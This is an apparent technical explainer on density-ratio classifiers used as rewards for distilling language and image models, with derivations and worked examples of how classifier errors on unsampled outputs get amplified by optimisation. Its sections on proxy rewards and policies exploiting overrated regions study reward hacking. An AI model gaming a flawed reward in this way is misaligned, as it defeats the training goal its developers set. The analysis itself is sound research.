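# Extrapolation errors of density-ratio classifiers used as rewards

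## How a classifier becomes a reward, and what its training leaves undetermined

A density-ratio classifier learns to tell samples from two probability distributions apart, and in doing so estimates how much more likely any given output is under one distribution than under the other. Machine-learning researchers use such classifiers to train a system by imitation when they have examples of the behaviour they want but no formula for its quality. The examples (expert driving, a stronger model's text, photographs) form one set of samples, and the system's own attempts form the other. The classifier's score for a new attempt then becomes a reward, a number that the training algorithm adjusts the system to increase. The classifier gives a score to every possible attempt, but its training directly constrains that score only on outputs that one of the two sources has produced, and on other outputs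 the score can be wrong by any amount.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small open models (the students) to answer as OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) does. They could collect the teacher's answers but not the probabilities behind them, so they could not train a student to match those probabilities directly. The usual alternative, according to *SODA* (2026), is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text. Ye and colleagues did this for one pass through the data, then switched to reinforcement learning. The student answered a prompt, a classifier scored the answer given the prompt, and the algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. They built the classifier from the student network by adding an output layer that turns the network's state at the last word into a single number.

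In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs in a given situation. Here the policy is the student, which assigns probabilities to whole answers x given a prompt. The teacher's distribution over answers is the reference distribution, p. The student that supplied the classifier's negative examples is the training policy, q, and the student after optimisation against the classifier is the updated policy. Many researchers call the classifier a discriminator.

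### From the logistic loss to the log ratio

Let D(x), a number between 0 and 1, be the classifier's probability that x came from the reference distribution. The logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy, charges −log D(x) for each reference sample and −log(1 − D(x)) for each policy sample. With equally many of both, and averaged over unlimited data, the loss is

L(D) = −Σ p(x) log D(x) − Σ q(x) log(1 − D(x)),

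where both sums run over all possible outputs.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, minimised this loss one output at a time. Suppose that D can take any value at x regardless of its values elsewhere. Only two terms then involve D(x), namely −p log D and −q log(1 − D). Their derivative with respect to D is −p/D + q/(1 − D), which equals zero when p(1 − D) = qD, that is, when

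D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The second derivative, p/D² + q/(1 − D)², is positive, so this is a minimum. Since 1 − D equals q/(p + q), dividing D by 1 − D leaves p/q. The logarithm of that quotient is the classifier's logit:

log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p(x)/q(x)).

The density ratio is p(x)/q(x). The logit is log 10, about 2.3, for an answer that the teacher gives ten times as often as the student does, and 0 for an answer that both give equally often.

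The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks includes an exercise to carry out this minimisation and state the assumptions it needs. The assumption of balanced classes matters least, because with k reference samples for every policy sample, the logit shifts by the constant log k and the ordering of outputs stays the same. Assuming that D can be chosen separately at every x is a much larger idealisation, because a network's outputs at different points depend on the same weights. At least one of p(x) and q(x) must also be positive, since otherwise there is nothing to minimise at x.

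Ye and colleagues used a pairwise variant, the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes one teacher answer and one student answer to the same prompt and penalises the classifier unless the teacher's scores higher. This barely changes the optimal score. Given two answers y and y′, one from each source, the odds that y is the teacher's are p(y)q(y′) to p(y′)q(y), and the optimal difference in scores is the logarithm of those odds. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, accordingly prove that the optimal score is the log density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant has no effect on training because their algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. In their example, the teacher splits 80 to 20 between two kinds of answer and the student 20 to 80, so the optimal scores differ by log 16, about 2.77.

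### Sampled on both sides, on one side, on neither

Suppose that a prompt asking why the sky is blue admits four kinds of answer, with the following invented probabilities (logarithms are natural).

| Answer | p (teacher) | q (student) | D = p/(p + q) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.18 |
| Explanation with a worked example | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.9975 | 5.99 |
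| Explanation that first restates the question | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| One word repeated a thousand times | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | undefined |

If we draw 500 answers from each model and train the classifier on them, the short explanation appears about 300 times among the teacher's answers and 250 times among the student's. The two terms of the loss pull the logit in opposite directions and balance near its true value. Sampling noise typically moves the estimated logit by about 0.06, and this error shrinks with more data. The classifier can therefore learn the ratio where both models supply plenty of samples.

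The worked example is different because the student's sample may not contain one. About 200 teacher answers do, but the expected number among the student's 500 is one half, and the chance of drawing none is 0.999 to the power 500, or 61 per cent. The loss for this kind of answer is then −200 log D, which keeps falling as D approaches 1, so no finite logit minimises it. The loss on a teacher sample is 0.0025 at the true logit of 5.99 and 0.000006 at a logit of 12, so gradient descent keeps raising the logit, but ever more slowly, and the final value depends on the length of training and any constraints on the network. For the restated question the situation is reversed, and the logit can fall without limit. In both cases the logit has the right sign, but its size is close to arbitrary. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017)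 considers the extreme case, in which the best classifier equals 1 on all reference samples and 0 on all generated ones. The formula for D gives this result when p and q have no outputs in common.

Some training recipes limit how large the logit can grow. *TAD* (2026), a method for distilling robot policies from a teacher's recorded trajectories, uses label smoothing, which sets the classifier's target to 0.9 for teacher samples and 0.1 for student samples, instead of 1 and 0. Repeating the minimisation with these targets gives D = (0.9p + 0.1q)/(p + q), which stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so the optimal logit stays within ±2.2. However, the logit no longer equals the log ratio. In the worked example, the logit would be 2.18, while the log ratio is 5.99.

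For the repeated word, both probabilities are zero, so both terms of the loss vanish. Two classifiers that differ only in whether they give it D = 0.001 or D = 0.999 therefore have the same loss on any sample. Label smoothing doesn't change this, because it affects the loss only at sampled outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the classifier "does not need to be defined" outside the supports of the two distributions (the sets of outputs with positive probability). This is enough for their proof, which evaluates D only on samples from p and q. A reward needs to be defined on other outputs too, because optimisation moves the updated policy towards outputs that q did not favour, especially those that score well. A network still returns some number for the repeated word, and that number comes from what *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes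 as the smoothness and generalisation of the parametric model.

### True zeros and missing samples

Strictly, a language model cannot assign the zero probabilities in the table's last row. It writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and computes each possible token's probability with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for every token in the vocabulary and divides by the total. Exponentials are positive, so every token at every step, and therefore every finite text, has a positive probability unless the sampler discards improbable tokens. The teacher might produce the repeated word with probability 10⁻¹² and the student with probability 10⁻⁹. The log ratio would then be defined, and its value of −6.9 would be strongly unfavourable. But even 200,000 samples from the student, one for each prompt in Ye and colleagues' training set, would contain only 0.0002 such answers on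 average.

An output can be missing from the training data for two reasons. Off-support outputs have zero probability under both p and q, so their ratio is undefined and no classifier logit for them is right or wrong. Unsampled outputs have a tiny but positive probability and a definite ratio, but they don't appear in the sample. Extrapolation error, the gap between the classifier's logit and the true log ratio, is defined only for unsampled outputs. The loss on a finite sample has no term for either kind of output, so it can't distinguish them.

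Theorems in this literature tend to exclude the off-support region by assumption. Ma and colleagues assume that every response has positive probability under both teacher and student. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of both sources, which makes both densities positive everywhere and the optimal classifier unique, apart from sets of measure zero. These steps guarantee that a ratio exists, but not that there are training samples near where the policy will need them. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reserves the term "empirical discriminator" for a classifier trained on a finite dataset, to distinguish it from the optimal one computed from known densities.

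Rare events can also be mistaken for impossible ones on the reference side. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, considered a policy that has to match exactly how often an expert visits each combination of state and action. With finitely many demonstrations, most of those measured frequencies are zero, and exact matching would forbid the policy to visit the corresponding states "simply due to lack of data". They instead used a smoother measure of mismatch, which a classifier estimates. Generalisation is therefore part of the classifier's purpose, and removing it would defeat the reason for using a classifier.

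This is especially true of text. If each token in a 500-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵¹, and neither model is likely ever to write it twice. For almost any new answer, even a good one, the loss on the sample has no term. The classifier can learn the ratio only for kinds of answer, as grouped by its internal features. The rows of the table represent these kinds. Whether a new answer counts as sampled then depends on how closely it resembles the training samples, with no sharp boundary.

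### Three rewards and a penalty

Practitioners turn the classifier into a reward in three common ways. The table gives each formula in terms of the logit ℓ, along with its range and its value for the first three answers about the sky.

| Reward | As a function of ℓ | Range | Short explanation | Worked example | Restated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | below 0 | −0.61 | −0.0025 | −6.21 |
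| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | above 0 | 0.79 | 5.99 | 0.002 |
| Logit | ℓ | all real numbers | 0.18 | 5.99 | −6.21 |

All three rise with ℓ, so they rank outputs identically, and the logit is the sum of the other two. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write them as functions of the log density ratio and match them to different measures of the distance between expert and policy. As the classifier grows more confident that an output is the reference's, log D levels off towards 0, while −log(1 − D) and the logit increase without limit. The reward's sign also matters when a policy collects a reward at every step of an episode that can end early. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, point out that −log(1 − D) encourages long episodes because it is always positive, and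 log D encourages short ones because it is always negative, whether or not the behaviour resembles the expert's.

Many recent methods maximise the expected reward minus a KL penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated policy from the training policy. This divergence is the average, over the updated policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the training policy. A reward weight, λ, sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that, with the exact log ratio as reward and λ = 1, the best policy under this objective is the reference distribution itself. This holds only if the penalty is measured from the same q that supplied the negative examples. It does not hold for methods that keep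 penalising distance from a fixed starting model while drawing negatives from later versions of the policy.

### Frozen and refreshed classifiers

In the original generative adversarial network of 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues retrained the classifier throughout, alternating between updating it and updating an image generator, with one step each in their experiments. The negatives were always newly generated images. They didn't need reinforcement learning because they could differentiate through the classifier into the generator. The generator minimised log(1 − D) in their theory, but they recommended maximising log D in practice because it gives stronger gradients early in training, when the classifier confidently rejects the generator's images.

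In 2016, Ho and Ermon applied the same alternating training to simulated control, replacing images with state–action pairs and using the classifier's output as a cost for a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their D is the probability that a sample came from the policy, and their cost is log D, which corresponds to the reward −log(1 − D) in the notation used here. Researchers training text generators also used the classifier's output as a reward, because sampling a word is a discrete step that blocks the gradient. Ye and colleagues cited this reason in 2025. The same year, *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* used a classifier's estimate of the log density ratio as the reward for distilling a diffusion language model.

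A frozen classifier is the simpler alternative. Beltran-Velez and colleagues train a classifier for 10,000 steps to separate photographs from a generator's images, freeze it, and then fine-tune the generator for 3,000 steps with the classifier's logit as the reward. The ratio's meaning stays the same because q is always the initial generator. But the classifier never trains on the updated generator's outputs, no matter how little they resemble the photographs or the initial generator's images.

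Refreshing the classifier adds the policy's new outputs to its negative examples. If the student drifts towards the repeated word, that word appears in the next batch of student samples, the loss then includes a term for it, and D falls there. This correction comes only after the policy has begun to produce the output. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) refit the classifier for a related reason: one trained only against the initial policy can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the current policy's answers from the demonstrations.

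Refreshing also reduces coverage. Ma and colleagues observe that answers missing from the student's latest samples drop out of the classifier's training even though the student can still produce them, so the team fills half of each batch of comparisons with older ones. *TAD* keeps the latest four batches of student samples, and Wiliński and colleagues give equal weight to the initial data and a store of recent answers. These remedies all redefine q as a mixture of past and present policies, which changes the ratio. In Ma and colleagues' two-answer example, a store of older answers split evenly between the two kinds reduces the gap in optimal scores from 2.77 to 2.01.

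## What the mathematics says about optimising an unreliable ratio

The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows how an error in the classifier's logit changes the policy. Let π be a candidate for the updated policy and r(x) the reward for output x. Beltran-Velez and colleagues write the objective as

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ q),

where KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/q(x)). Now multiply q by the exponential of the weighted reward and rescale:

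π*(x) = q(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ q(x) exp(λ r(x)).

Taking logarithms gives λ r(x) = log(π*(x)/q(x)) + log Z. When this replaces the reward in the objective, the terms in log q cancel and leave

λ J(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only optimal policy. Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of q.

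If the reward is the logit, then r(x) = log(p(x)/q(x)) + e(x), where e(x) is the classifier's error at x. The best policy becomes

π*(x) ∝ p(x)^λ q(x)^(1−λ) exp(λ e(x)).

When λ = 1 and there is no error, this policy is p, a result that Beltran-Velez and colleagues build on. With an error e(x) and the same λ, it is p(x) exp(e(x)), rescaled. An error of 1 multiplies an output's probability by 2.7 before rescaling, an error of 5 by 148, and an error of 10 by 22,000. Only differences in error between outputs change the policy, because Z cancels any error that is the same at every output.

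### One region in a million

Suppose that the policy already matches the reference, so that p = q and the true log ratio is zero everywhere. The classifier is right except in one region, a set of outputs with a total probability of 10⁻⁶, where its logit is too high by e. After the tilt, the region's share of the updated policy is

10⁻⁶ exp(λe) / (1 − 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ exp(λe)).

The share is one half when exp(λe) = 999,999, or λe ≈ 13.8.

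| λe | Error at λ = 1 | Error at λ = 10 | D in the region at λ = 10 (correct value 0.50) | Region's share of the updated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 90% |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 99.8% |

When the true odds are even, the region dominates at λ = 1 only if the classifier assigns odds of a million to one in favour of the reference. At λ = 10, a classifier probability of 0.80 for the reference is enough.

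Training would probably not reveal either error. Two sets of 10,000 samples, one from each source, contain 0.02 outputs from the region on average, so the chance that even one appears is about 2 per cent. Even with unlimited test data, the error of 13.8 would raise the average loss per sample by only 0.000006, from log 2, or 0.693, for a classifier that is right everywhere.

The KL penalty permits the move because it grows only with the logarithm of the region's rarity. Putting half the policy's probability there produces a divergence of 6.2, and putting all of it there produces a divergence of log(10⁶), or 13.8. If the region were a thousand times rarer, a training set of the same size would contain a thousandth as many samples from it, but the error needed to move half the policy's probability there would rise only from 13.8 to 20.7.

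These figures depend on using the logit as the reward. The reward log D cannot exceed 0, which is 0.69 above its correct value of −0.69 in this example. At λ = 1, even a completely confident classifier can only double the region's probability, and λ has to reach about 20 before the region can take half the policy's probability. However, the optimum is no longer p. With an exact classifier and λ = 1, log D gives a policy proportional to pq/(p + q), which stays low wherever either p or q is low. The reward −log(1 − D) has no upper limit, and its optimum with an exact classifier and λ = 1 is (p + q)/2, only halfway to the reference.

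The classifier's inputs determine what counts as a region. Beltran-Velez and colleagues' classifier takes as input only the features that a fixed, pretrained network extracts from an image. They prove that tilting by such a reward changes how often each combination of features occurs but not the relative probabilities of images with the same features. An error in the reward therefore raises or lowers the probabilities of all those images by the same factor. At λ = 1, with an exact ratio of feature frequencies, the optimum is the policy closest to q in KL divergence among those that match the reference's feature frequencies. Coarser features make regions larger and so more likely to appear in the training sample, but the policy then keeps any faults that the features don't capture.

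### The optimum and the policy that training reaches

Real training does not reach π*. If the trained policy's objective is Δ below the maximum, the identity above implies that the policy's divergence from π* is exactly λΔ. From this, Beltran-Velez and colleagues derive a bound for any feature-based quantity with values between −C and C. Its average under the trained policy differs from its average under the reference by at most C√(2λΔ), plus the difference between its averages under π* and the reference. Better optimisation shrinks only the first term. In the example, when π* puts half its probability on the region, perfect optimisation reduces the first term to zero, but the frequency of the region's outputs is still wrong by one half.

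Poor optimisation can therefore protect the policy for a time. An algorithm that learns only from the rewards of outputs it has sampled would have about a 10 per cent chance of sampling the overrated region in its first 100,000 draws from q. It can't reinforce outputs it has never produced, although it may approach the region through neighbouring outputs if those also score well. Beltran-Velez and colleagues use adjoint matching, which differentiates the classifier's logit with respect to the image and adjusts the generator accordingly. Such a method can follow a rising score towards an overrated region before sampling anything there.

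### Too much weight on an exact ratio

A policy can leave the reference behind even when the classifier makes no errors at all. Take a single number as the output, with p normal with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and q = N(3,1). The true log ratio is

−x²/2 + (x − 3)²/2 = −3x + 4.5.

Tilting q by λ times this line shifts its mean by −3λ and leaves its variance unchanged, so the optimum is N(3 − 3λ, 1). At λ = 1 this is N(0,1), the reference. At λ = 2 it is N(−3,1), which is as far from the reference as q but on the other side, and at λ = 10 it is N(−27,1). Without a KL penalty there is no finite optimum, because the reward keeps growing as x decreases.

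The true ratio at x = −27 is about 10³⁷. The reference's density there is about 10¹⁵⁸ times smaller than at its peak, but q's density is even smaller. A high ratio means that an output is more probable under the reference than under q, but the output may still be extremely improbable under both.

The effect doesn't need extreme values. In the earlier sky example, the teacher gives a worked example 39.9 per cent of the time and the student 0.1 per cent. With the exact ratio as reward, the student matches the teacher's frequencies at λ = 1 but gives the worked example 99.5 per cent of the time at λ = 2. Loss of variety at a high λ, such as the collapse Beltran-Velez and colleagues saw in their image generators, is therefore not in itself evidence of extrapolation error.

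In some cases even the penalised objective has no optimum. If p and q are normal with the same mean but variances 2 and 1, the exact log ratio grows like x²/4. At λ = 2 that growth cancels the decay of q's tails, so Z is infinite and the objective can rise without limit. Beltran-Velez and colleagues assume a finite Z in their proposition.

### Outputs that the training policy cannot produce

If q(x) = 0, then π*(x) = 0 however high the reward, because any policy that gave x a positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from q. Under an exact penalty, the arbitrary logits in the off-support region therefore can't affect the optimal policy. But the policy also can never learn to produce outputs that the reference produces and q cannot. To recover the reference's feature distribution, Beltran-Velez and colleagues have to assume that the initial generator produces every combination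 of features found in the data.

In practice this protects much less, because few models have exact zeros. In a language model, the penalty is finite and grows only logarithmically as an output's probability under the reference model falls. In flow-based image generators, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, the density of the final image is too unreliable to use in a penalty. Beltran-Velez and colleagues instead add random noise at each step and penalise the divergence between whole sampling paths. With this noise, the set of possible images has no sharp edge. The final images follow π* only if the noise follows a particular schedule, which makes the end of the path independent of its start.

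The penalty's anchor also matters. Suppose an algorithm resets the anchor to its latest policy after each round, while the classifier stays frozen. Starting from q with λ = 1, the first round gives a policy proportional to q exp(r), the second q exp(2r), and the tenth q exp(10r), which is the same policy that a single round at λ = 10 would give.

### From training error to error under the updated policy

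Suppose that the classifier's error is small on average over its training distribution, the mixture μ = (p + q)/2. The average under π may be much larger, but there is an upper limit. Multiply and divide by μ, then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

Σ π|e| = Σ μ · (π/μ) · |e| ≤ √(Σ μ e²) · √(Σ π²/μ).

The first factor is the root-mean-square error over the training mixture. The sum inside the second factor is 1 + χ²(π ‖ μ), where χ²(π ‖ μ) = Σ (π − μ)²/μ is the chi-squared divergence. This divergence measures how much π differs from μ, and it grows very quickly when π favours outputs that are rare under μ.

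In the one-in-a-million example with an error of 13.8, the root-mean-square error over the training mixture is 0.0138. Once half the policy's probability is in the region, the second factor is 500 and the bound is 6.9. The average error under the new policy is half of 13.8, which is also 6.9, so the bound is tight here.

When the policy matches the reference, the second factor in the bound is at most 1.41, because p makes up half of the mixture and π/μ therefore can't exceed 2. In the example of the two normal distributions, the factor rises to about 127 at N(−3,1), the optimum for λ = 2, and to about 10¹⁵⁸ at the optimum for λ = 10. So a classifier with a low training error is reliable up to the reference, but this argument gives almost no assurance beyond it.

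The factor is infinite if π gives any probability to outputs where μ is zero. It can also be infinite when μ is positive everywhere. For example, if the updated policy is N(0,2), its tails are heavy enough compared with those of N(0,1) and N(3,1) that the sum, here an integral, diverges. When the factor is infinite, the classifier's average training error guarantees nothing about its error under the updated policy, though that error may still be small if the classifier happens to extrapolate well.

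Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the same change of measure to reward functions in general. They assume that a proxy reward has a known correlation with the true reward over the behaviour of a trusted starting policy. They show that the true reward then improves by at least the gain in proxy reward, scaled by the correlation, minus a penalty that grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. This bound holds only if the new policy is limited to behaviour that the starting policy produces with positive probability. For any other behaviour, the assumed correlation does not constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

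A penalty of this kind is far stricter about rare regions than a KL penalty. In the one-in-a-million example, giving the region a share w of the policy's probability adds about 1,000w to the root chi-squared divergence. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy therefore stays out of the region unless the error there exceeds 1,000. Under the KL penalty at λ = 1, an error of 13.8 is enough to move half the policy's probability into the region. The divergence can be hard to measure. In their continuous control tasks, Liu and colleagues estimate it with another density-ratio classifier, which has to extrapolate in the same places. For language models, they can calculate it without a classifier from the two policies' own probabilities.

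### Long outputs

The problem grows with the length of the output. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ratio estimation for sequences, from molecular simulation to language models, where samples from one process are used to study another, the target. It distinguishes cases where the target can produce sequences that the sampled process cannot, cases where the two overlap but their ratio is unbounded, and cases where they concentrate on different lower-dimensional sets and no ratio exists.

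If the ratios at successive steps are independent and identically distributed, the factor for a whole sequence is the factor for one step raised to the power of the length:

1 + χ²(T steps) = (1 + χ²(one step))^T.

With a divergence of 0.02 per token, a 500-token answer has a value of about 20,000, and the error bound's second factor is its square root, 141. With 0.1 per token, the value is about 5 × 10²⁰. These numbers illustrate the growth but don't predict it for any model, because tokens in real text are not independent. They also measure only the distance from q. The training mixture includes the reference as well, so this growth occurs unless the policy moves towards p token by token.

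Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about gaps in coverage. They conclude that if the second process sometimes makes a transition that is impossible under the first, the two distributions over whole sequences are mutually singular, meaning that they share no sequences. Their argument establishes only that some sequences are possible under one process and impossible under the other. Sequences that avoid the forbidden transition may still have a valid ratio, though they become scarcer as length increases. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a forbidden transition, only 0.7 per cent of 500-step sequences avoid it.

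Chen and colleagues give a sounder account of truncation, which practitioners often apply to large ratios to keep an estimate stable. They say it helps when the ratio exists but varies too much, but can't supply information about places the data never reached, where a fitted ratio model returns "extrapolation rather than estimation". Applied to a classifier's reward, truncation limits how far an error can tilt the policy, but it doesn't distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones. With the logit confined to ±2.2, an output's probability can rise by at most a factor of 81 at λ = 1, but the limit is about 10¹⁹ at λ = 10.

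### Why favourable errors are the ones acted on

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound treats positive and negative errors alike, but optimisation favours outputs whose scores are too high. Suppose that q gives equal probability to 1,000 kinds of output, all with the same true log ratio, and that the classifier's errors on them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A policy that picks one kind at random has an expected error of zero. A policy that picks the highest-scoring kind gets the largest of the 1,000 errors, so it scores about 3.2 higher on average, although its true log ratio is the same.

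A KL penalty weakens this selection. At λ = 1 the average error under the tilted policy is about 1, because tilting a standard normal distribution by exp(λe) moves its mean to λ. At λ = 10 nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring few, and the average is again about 3.2. The classifier is equally inaccurate in all these cases, but the average error rises as the policy responds more strongly to the score.

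Overestimates can also do more damage than underestimates of the same size. An underestimate can remove at most the probability that a region should have had, which is one in a million in the earlier example. An overestimate can give that region almost all of the probability. Underestimates can do serious damage in large regions, but the training samples cover those regions.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because a network's outputs at similar points depend on the same weights and tend to be wrong together. This correlation gives the policy fewer separate draws to select from, but it also makes each overrated region broader and so easier for a training algorithm to find.

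### A guarantee from finite samples

The bound on the updated policy's error needs a figure for the root-mean-square error in training. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem that can supply one. They train a classifier to distinguish the state–action pairs of the current policy from those of the starting policy, and take the exponential of its logit as the ratio of the two frequencies. If the classifier can represent M different functions, one of which is exactly right, and n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, their result simplifies to

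average error in the ratio ≤ (2β(1 + β)/√α) · √(4B) · (log(M/δ)/n)^(1/4),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α and β are lower and upper limits on every ratio that the classifier can represent, and B = ½ log(1 + β) + ½ log(1 + 1/α). For infinite families of functions, the theorem has a further term for how well M functions approximate the rest.

Because of the fourth root, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. The constants are a bigger obstacle. Consider­ing an example with ratios between 0.01 and 100, a classifier with only about 1,100 possible settings, and 95 per cent confidence, the formula limits the average error to about 154,000 with 10,000 samples from each source, although no ratio can exceed 100. Bringing the limit below 1 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ samples. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance at these settings, though real classifiers may be much more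 accurate than it guarantees, since a worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic.

The limits α and β also remove much of the difficulty by assumption. They exclude outputs that only one source can produce, as well as the two normal distributions above, whose ratio takes every positive value. With limits of 0.01 and 100, the error in the logit cannot exceed 9.2 for any output, sampled or not. An error of 9.2 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million region under the policy to 1 per cent at λ = 1 and to nearly 100 per cent at λ = 10. Liu and colleagues suggest clipping the ratio to enforce the limits. But if the true ratio goes outside them, a clipped classifier cannot represent it, which violates the theorem's other assumption.

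The theorem averages the error over the starting policy's behaviour only. A step in its proof is more useful here because it bounds the logit's mean squared error over an equal mixture of both sources. The square root of that error is the first factor in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Multiplying it by √(1 + χ²(π ‖ μ)) extends the guarantee to an updated policy π, but the guarantee weakens as π moves away from μ.

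All of this applies to a classifier that has reached the minimum of its training loss. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method's code updated its classifier so few times that, in a traffic simulation, the loss stayed near 2 log 2 (about 1.4), the summed loss over the two sources for a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input. More training brought the loss below 0.2. In two other environments, the logits stayed small even with the longer schedule, and the team could not tell whether this was because training was incomplete or because the classifier failed to detect rare events.

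These derivations don't give the size of e for a real network. The example used 13.8 because at that value the region receives half of the policy's probability. An error of 0.1 would increase the region's share from 1 to 1.1 parts in a million at λ = 1. A training set with no samples from the region is equally consistent with both errors, so finding out which is more typical requires an experiment in which the true ratio is known.

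### What one refresh corrects

Suppose that the frozen classifier has done its damage and half of the policy's outputs now fall in the one-in-a-million region. After a refresh, this policy is the new q. It gives the region a probability of 0.5, while the reference still gives it 10⁻⁶, so the correct logit there has become

log(10⁻⁶/0.5) ≈ −13.1.

Of 10,000 new policy samples, about 5,000 lie in the region, and the 10,000 reference samples probably include none. A low D there now greatly reduces the loss, so the fitted logit will have the right sign, though it may fall well below the correct value of −13.1. Outside the region, samples are twice as likely under the reference as under the policy, so the correct logit is log 2, or 0.69. If the classifier outputs both correct logits, and the KL penalty now measures divergence from the new policy, one more optimisation at λ = 1 restores the reference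 exactly.

Overshooting does little harm in this case. If the logit falls to −20, the region ends up with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶, and the policy loses some outputs that the reference almost never produces. By acting on the overestimate, the policy generated the negative examples that remove it.

A refresh removes only the errors the policy has acted on. In the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of output with independent errors, if each refresh corrects only the highest-scoring kind, the largest remaining error still averages about 2.3 after nine rounds. Retraining a network also changes its output at points that neither sample contains, so new overestimates can appear as old ones disappear. An old error can also return once the policy has left the region where it occurred, unless the training set keeps earlier negatives.

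Policy sampling does not reveal underestimates in this way. If the classifier underrates something the reference does, the policy does it less, and the next batch of policy samples contains fewer examples of it. Reference samples can correct the error, since training raises the logit in a region with positives and hardly any negatives. But where reference samples are missing too, there are no labels to correct the low score, and further rounds of policy sampling do not provide them.

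One such omission is trivial, but many together may not be. Suppose a tenth of the reference's behaviour consists of 10,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵. A fixed set of 10,000 demonstrations would contain only about 950 of them. If the classifier underrates the other 9,050, the policy can lose about 9 per cent of what the reference does, however often the classifier is refreshed. Drawing new reference samples would gradually fill the gap. This is possible if the reference is a teacher model that still answers prompts, but not if it is a closed archive of demonstrations.

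## Measured errors of classifiers away from their training samples

When researchers choose both distributions themselves, they can calculate the true log ratio at any point and compare it with a trained classifier's logit. The difference is the error e(x) from the previous section, here with no policy optimising against it. Most of these experiments use normal distributions, and many find errors of tens or hundreds of nats. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so an error of 1 nat changes the estimated ratio by a factor of 2.7.)

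### Separable samples and infinite slopes

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, work through a case in which the classifier has exactly the right form. The reference is N(m,1) and the training policy is N(−m,1), so the true log ratio is

−(x − m)²/2 + (x + m)²/2 = 2mx.

A logistic regression with logit w₀ + w₁x can represent this line exactly, with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 2m, so any error must come from the finite sample or the training procedure.

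Suppose that every reference sample is positive and every policy sample is negative. With w₀ = 0, the loss on a sample x from either source is log(1 + exp(−w₁|x|)). This falls as w₁ rises, so no finite slope minimises the total loss. Only a sample on the wrong side of zero can stop the slope from growing, because its loss, log(1 + exp(w₁|x|)), rises roughly in proportion to the slope. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) makes the same point more generally, stating that the logistic loss is lowest for a function that is large and positive on one set of samples and large and negative on the other.

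For 10,000 samples from each source, the normal distribution gives these figures.

| m | True slope | KL divergence (nats) | Expected samples on the wrong side | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 27 | practically zero |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 0.63 | 53% |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed to avoid the problem grows exponentially with m².

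Gradient descent never reaches an infinite slope, and it may stop below the correct one. When m = 4, the correct slope is 8, but a slope of 5 already gives a typical reference sample a logit of 20 and a loss of 2 × 10⁻⁹, so most samples contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

### The 20-nat limit

The KL divergence of the reference from the training policy is the average true log ratio over reference samples. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) found that classifiers typically estimate the ratio well when this divergence is below about 20 nats, and often very badly when it is higher. The paper calls this failure, in which a classifier separates the two sets of samples almost perfectly but estimates the ratio poorly, the density-chasm problem.

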